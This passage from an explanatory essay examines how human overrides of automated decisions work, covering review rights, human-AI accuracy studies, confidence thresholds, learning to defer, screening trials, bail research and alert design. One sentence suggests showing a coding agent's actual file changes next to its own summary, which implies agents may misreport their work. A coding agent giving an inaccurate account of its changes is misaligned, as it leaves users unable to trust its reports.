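The reply is therefore strongest for slow decisions in which reviewers have information that the machine lacks, and weakest when they must catch rare errors in a long series of similar cases. Most of these laws use the same words for both situations, so they will probably work much better in some workplaces than in others.

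### How often does review change the result?

There is little direct evidence that legally required review improves decisions. Article 22, Article 22C and Article 14 don't require organisations to publish how often their reviewers change a result. The ICO's recruitment findings describe what managers do but not how many rejections they reverse. Uber's statement that people now take part in its decisions doesn't show how many wrongful suspensions they have prevented.

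KFF, a health research organisation, has figures on review after a decision in Medicare Advantage, the private health insurance plans that many older Americans use. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, so appeals changed about 9.6 per cent of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817).

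These figures cover decisions by people as well as software, so they don't measure how often machines are wrong. Refusals that nobody challenged may also have been more justified, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Even so, a right to review doesn't help people who never use it, such as the many Robodebt recipients who did not respond.

Published reversal rates would be useful but could mislead. Suppose that software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 30 of them wrongly, and that two reviewers each reverse 20 refusals. The first reads the files carefully and reverses 20 wrong refusals. The second picks at random and, on average, reverses 0.6 wrong refusals and 19.4 correct ones. Both have a reversal rate of 2 per cent, so a regulator can tell them apart only by finding out which refusals were wrong.

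## How should an override be designed?

A law can give someone the power to override a machine, but whether that power does any good depends on how the organisation arranges the work. Usually, a person makes the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as a bail judge does with a risk score. This arrangement has a poor record. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

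The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better party alone) ÷ standard deviation.

Across 370 comparisons, people and AI working together did somewhat worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (effect size g = −0.23, margin of error −0.39 to −0.07), though much better than people alone (g = 0.64). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

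One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right about 55 per cent of the time, the AI about 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, overrides work worst on tasks that people do badly, which are the tasks organisations have most reason to give to a machine.

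*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched for and read the studies. Across 171 comparisons, g was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), however, people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve, which suggests they were doing more than copying its answers.

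The 2026 update also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that designing an override should include deciding which cases a person sees.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The simplest way to divide cases is with a confidence threshold. The machine estimates how likely its answer is to be right, decides the case if the estimate is high enough, and otherwise passes it to a person.

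In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out where to put the threshold for fact-checking. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate, x, of the probability that each was true. Someone who follows the AI will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.5 that is no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62 per cent of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest, a little under half of the total.

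The researchers then tested several designs on new participants. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation:

| Who decides | What the person sees | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A person, every time | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| A person, every time | The AI's exact estimate | 72.3% |
| A person, every time | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI, every time | – | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person | No estimate for that statement | 74.7% |
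| The AI if confident, otherwise a person | The AI's exact estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than giving either all of them. When people had the final say on every statement, they lost accuracy mainly through overconfidence, which telling them to trust the AI more would not have addressed. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

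Professionals may make a different mistake. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar, radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. The researchers still made much the same recommendation, that each case should go to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

People can improve accuracy less when the AI is better. In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements of human accuracy to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would pass only 13.9 per cent of statements to people and would be right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.4 per cent for the AI alone. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

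A single threshold also ignores the fact that people are better at some kinds of case than others. Learning to defer, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to work by Madras and others in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, takes this into account. Developers train the system on people's past answers as well as the correct ones, so that it can estimate how likely each party is to be right. If all errors are equally costly, it passes a case on when

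P(person is right) > P(machine is right).

Suppose a benefits office has 100 claims that involve irregular earnings and 100 that involve long calculations:

| | Irregular earnings | Long calculations | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Person alone | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Machine keeps claims it is at least 75% sure of | 80 (machine) | 60 (person) | 140 |
| Learning to defer | 95 (person) | 70 (machine) | 165 |

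The threshold does worse than either party alone because it gives the person the claims that people handle badly. Learning to defer does better, but it needs a good record of people's decisions and is harder to compute. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that finding the best combination is NP-hard even for simple models, so no known efficient method always works, and recommends tuning a threshold instead.

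Hospitals have tested related designs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74 to 92 per cent. The model was better than radiologists at recognising the early stages of scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis.

In a much larger test in Sweden's breast screening programme, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that an earlier analysis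 found this cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference is the 12 per cent in AusDoc's headline, but chance could easily explain it. The trial does show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5 per cent compared with 73.8) with no more false alarms. A person still read every mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the benefit may not come from the routing.

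*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) explains that passing cases back and forth works poorly when each party has only part of the information needed. Suppose there are four possible answers. The machine has information that narrows them to two, and the person has different information that also narrows them to two, with only the right answer in both pairs. If each picks at random from its own pair, each is right half the time. Both are wrong in a quarter of cases, so even a referee who always chose the right party when there was one could be right in only 75 per cent of cases. Someone with both pieces of information would always be right. Child protection staff and their formula are in much the same position.

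### When the machine is confident and wrong

A threshold protects people only if the machine's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Designers check this by measuring calibration. A well-calibrated machine was right in about 95 per cent of the past cases where it gave 95 per cent confidence. But calibration is an average over familiar cases. When a case is unlike the training data, the machine may still give high confidence because the case shares a few features with cases it usually gets right.

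Suppose a machine assigns 95 per cent confidence to its decisions in 1,000 ordinary cases and gets 950 right. It assigns the same confidence to its decisions in ten cases of a new kind and gets them all wrong. Its overall accuracy is 94.1 per cent, so its calibration still looks good. If cases below a confidence threshold go to a person, a threshold of 90 per cent sends none of the ten new cases, and a threshold of 96 per cent sends all 1,010 cases.

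MYCIN's advice on cholera had the same weakness. Learning to defer doesn't solve the problem, because there are no past examples of the new kind of case to learn from.

Designers can add a separate test of how closely a case resembles earlier ones, though it will miss cases that differ in some way nobody measured. They can also send people a random sample of the cases the machine is sure about. A 5 per cent sample would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the chance grows if such cases keep coming. Designers can also let the people affected ask for a review, however confident the machine was.

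Reaching a person may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

### Showing how uncertain the machine is

If a person must decide every case, the designers can at least display the machine's confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, this raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, and a simple three-level signal worked as well as an exact probability. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases itself, showing people its estimate for the others made almost no difference. The 2024 review found that displaying confidence had no significant effect on how well humans and AI performed together.

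Displaying an AI's confidence also changes how much effort people put in. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly balanced. This is efficient if the AI is right, but people check its most confident mistakes least.

A score can also be uncertain because an equally good model might have given a different one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. The researchers built two models with the same method but slightly different historical data. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to be admitted. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one score, chosen at random.

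Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers never saw how uncertain the scores were, so the experiment doesn't test whether telling them would help, but it suggests that a warning would have changed few decisions there. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to spend their attention.

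The study could have missed an effect large enough to matter to individual applicants. It could rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point, and the university admitted only about 4 per cent of the applicants on whom the models disagreed. For these applicants, a one-point effect would change the chance of admission by about a quarter.

### Limiting the grounds for an override

An organisation can allow overrides only for listed facts that someone else can check, such as a payslip or a court record. This should prevent many false exceptions, because a reviewer can't act on a vague impression.

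Research on bail in Harris County, Texas, gives some idea of what the list might contain. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, they found all the simple decision rules that predicted the rulings nearly as well as the best one. They called a ruling unexplainable if every one of these rules failed to predict it. Such rulings made up 2 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the magistrate.

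The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample. Every unexplainable ruling in the sample involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county that the dataset lacked, or a detail of the case that nobody had entered. The first two are easy to list and check, and they may not require an override, since a clerk can correct the record and run the formula again.

The unrecorded details are harder to list. Almost any hearing will contain some, so finding one doesn't prove that it explains the ruling. The study also doesn't show that the unusual rulings were right, and its other results support some limits on discretion. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76 per cent of the time but with each other's only about 55 per cent. Lee and colleagues also cite research in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override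 a recommendation to impose harsher bail terms on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

However, a list of permitted exceptions is itself a rule written in advance, and few designers would have listed a broken leg. An organisation could instead apply Meehl's four tests to whatever fact comes up, or allow unlisted reasons if a second person agrees.

### Requiring a reason or a second person

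Hospital software already makes some alerts harder to override than others. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a doctor can usually dismiss by acknowledging a warning, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. A doctor can get past some hard stops by consulting a pharmacist or specialist.

Easy and difficult overrides both carry risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since a large share of alerts are irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. However, an alert that was nearly a hard stop caused clinically important delays in treatment.

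Having to give a reason for an override makes a reviewer pause and gives others something to check. It also lets users tell designers what the rule overlooked. Palme complains that software usually carries knowledge only from the people who design it to the people who must use it.

However, if reviewers have to give a reason only when they disagree with the machine, agreeing is easier. Palme's cable television company let customers add channels on its website but made them write a letter to cancel one. An organisation that profits from a machine's decisions could similarly discourage overrides by making them harder. Organisations could reduce the bias towards agreeing by also asking reviewers to explain a random sample of their agreements.

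A second person helps most if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each of them would approve 20 per cent of unjustified overrides. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent get past both, compared with 20 per cent if the second person just trusts the first. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either kind alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. So a second reviewer should probably examine the evidence before hearing the first one's argument. A second review causes delay, which rules it out when there are only seconds to act.

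### Evidence that does not come from the machine

Having the machine explain its answers is a limited remedy when reviewers depend on the machine's own account. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers, but it measured that gain against people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

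*Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* reports a randomised trial in which medical records software showed doctors red flags, signs that a patient's circumstances might be interfering with treatment. Some came from a questionnaire the patient had filled in. When the software displayed a red flag before the appointment, the odds that the doctor asked about it were 3.6 times as high. If there was a real problem behind the flag, the odds that the doctor changed the care plan to allow for it were about 11 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise (the second could be anywhere from 2 to 56), but they are in the same direction as the results from child protection.

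In this trial, the software relayed information that the patient supplied. A benefits office could likewise show its officer the claimant's account next to the calculated debt, and a coding agent could show the actual changes to the user's files next to its summary. Collecting and reading such evidence takes time, so it is most worthwhile for cases that the machine has already referred to a person.

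### Keeping score

An organisation that records each override, the reason for it and what happened afterwards can learn which reviewers and which reasons to trust, but this takes time. Suppose a good reviewer is right in 60 per cent of overrides. After 20 overrides, there is about a one in eight chance that the reviewer has been right in fewer than half and looks bad. After 100, the chance is under 2 per cent. A reviewer who overrides the machine in about 6 per cent of cases, like the one in the earlier arithmetic, needs some 1,700 cases to reach 100 overrides.

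Many outcomes are also misleading or, as in the bail study, missing. If a caseworker overrides a low score to visit a child and the child comes to no harm, the visit may have prevented harm or been unnecessary. Assigning cases to reviewers at random, much as the bail court's rota did, makes comparisons fairer. Reviewers' agreements with the machine need checking too, because if only overrides are checked, a reviewer who approves everything will have no recorded mistakes.

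Once there is a reliable record, software can use it to send cases to suitable reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a system that learns from results as it goes. The test used real people's labels for small pictures, sorted into three groups that stood in for three experts. The system learned to send pictures to the more suitable expert, and did so more accurately than random selection. The researchers had added errors to the labels, so real reviewers may be harder to tell apart.

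Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that adjusting their fact-checking thresholds to each participant's ability would have helped very little. Adjusting for ability helps more where people differ consistently and by a wide margin, as the bail judges did. Even there, reviewers who are scored may stop overriding altogether if they expect blame for a bad override but not for a missed one.

### Three designs for the alcohol lock

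The lock can block the car, let the driver go and report it, or open with a code from an emergency operator:

| | John's heart attack, no signal | The same emergency with a signal | A drunk driver with no emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Mary cannot drive | Mary cannot drive, but can call for help | Cannot drive |
| Allow and report | Mary drives and explains later | Mary drives and explains later | Can drive, and may face a penalty |
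| Remote code | Mary cannot drive | The operator releases the lock or sends help | Must deceive the operator |

The remote code has most of the features that make an override work. The operator is sober, can question Mary, and has information she lacks, such as how soon an ambulance could arrive. The operator can withhold the code and send a helicopter instead. The next day, the service can check with the hospital whether there was an emergency, and learn which stories and which operators to trust. The call takes time, though an urgent case would need a call for medical advice anyway.

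A lock could switch to allowing and reporting when it can't reach the network, as in places like John's cottage, but drivers would soon learn to block its antenna. Palme says that people are very clever at getting round restrictions, and a strict lock gives them more reason to try.

The lock does have one useful measure of risk, how far the driver is over the limit. It could allow an unapproved start only when there is no signal and the reading is below a second, higher limit, and report the trip once it reconnects. Mary had drunk only a little too much, so this lock would probably have let her drive. If she had drunk much more, the car would not have started, and John would still have died.
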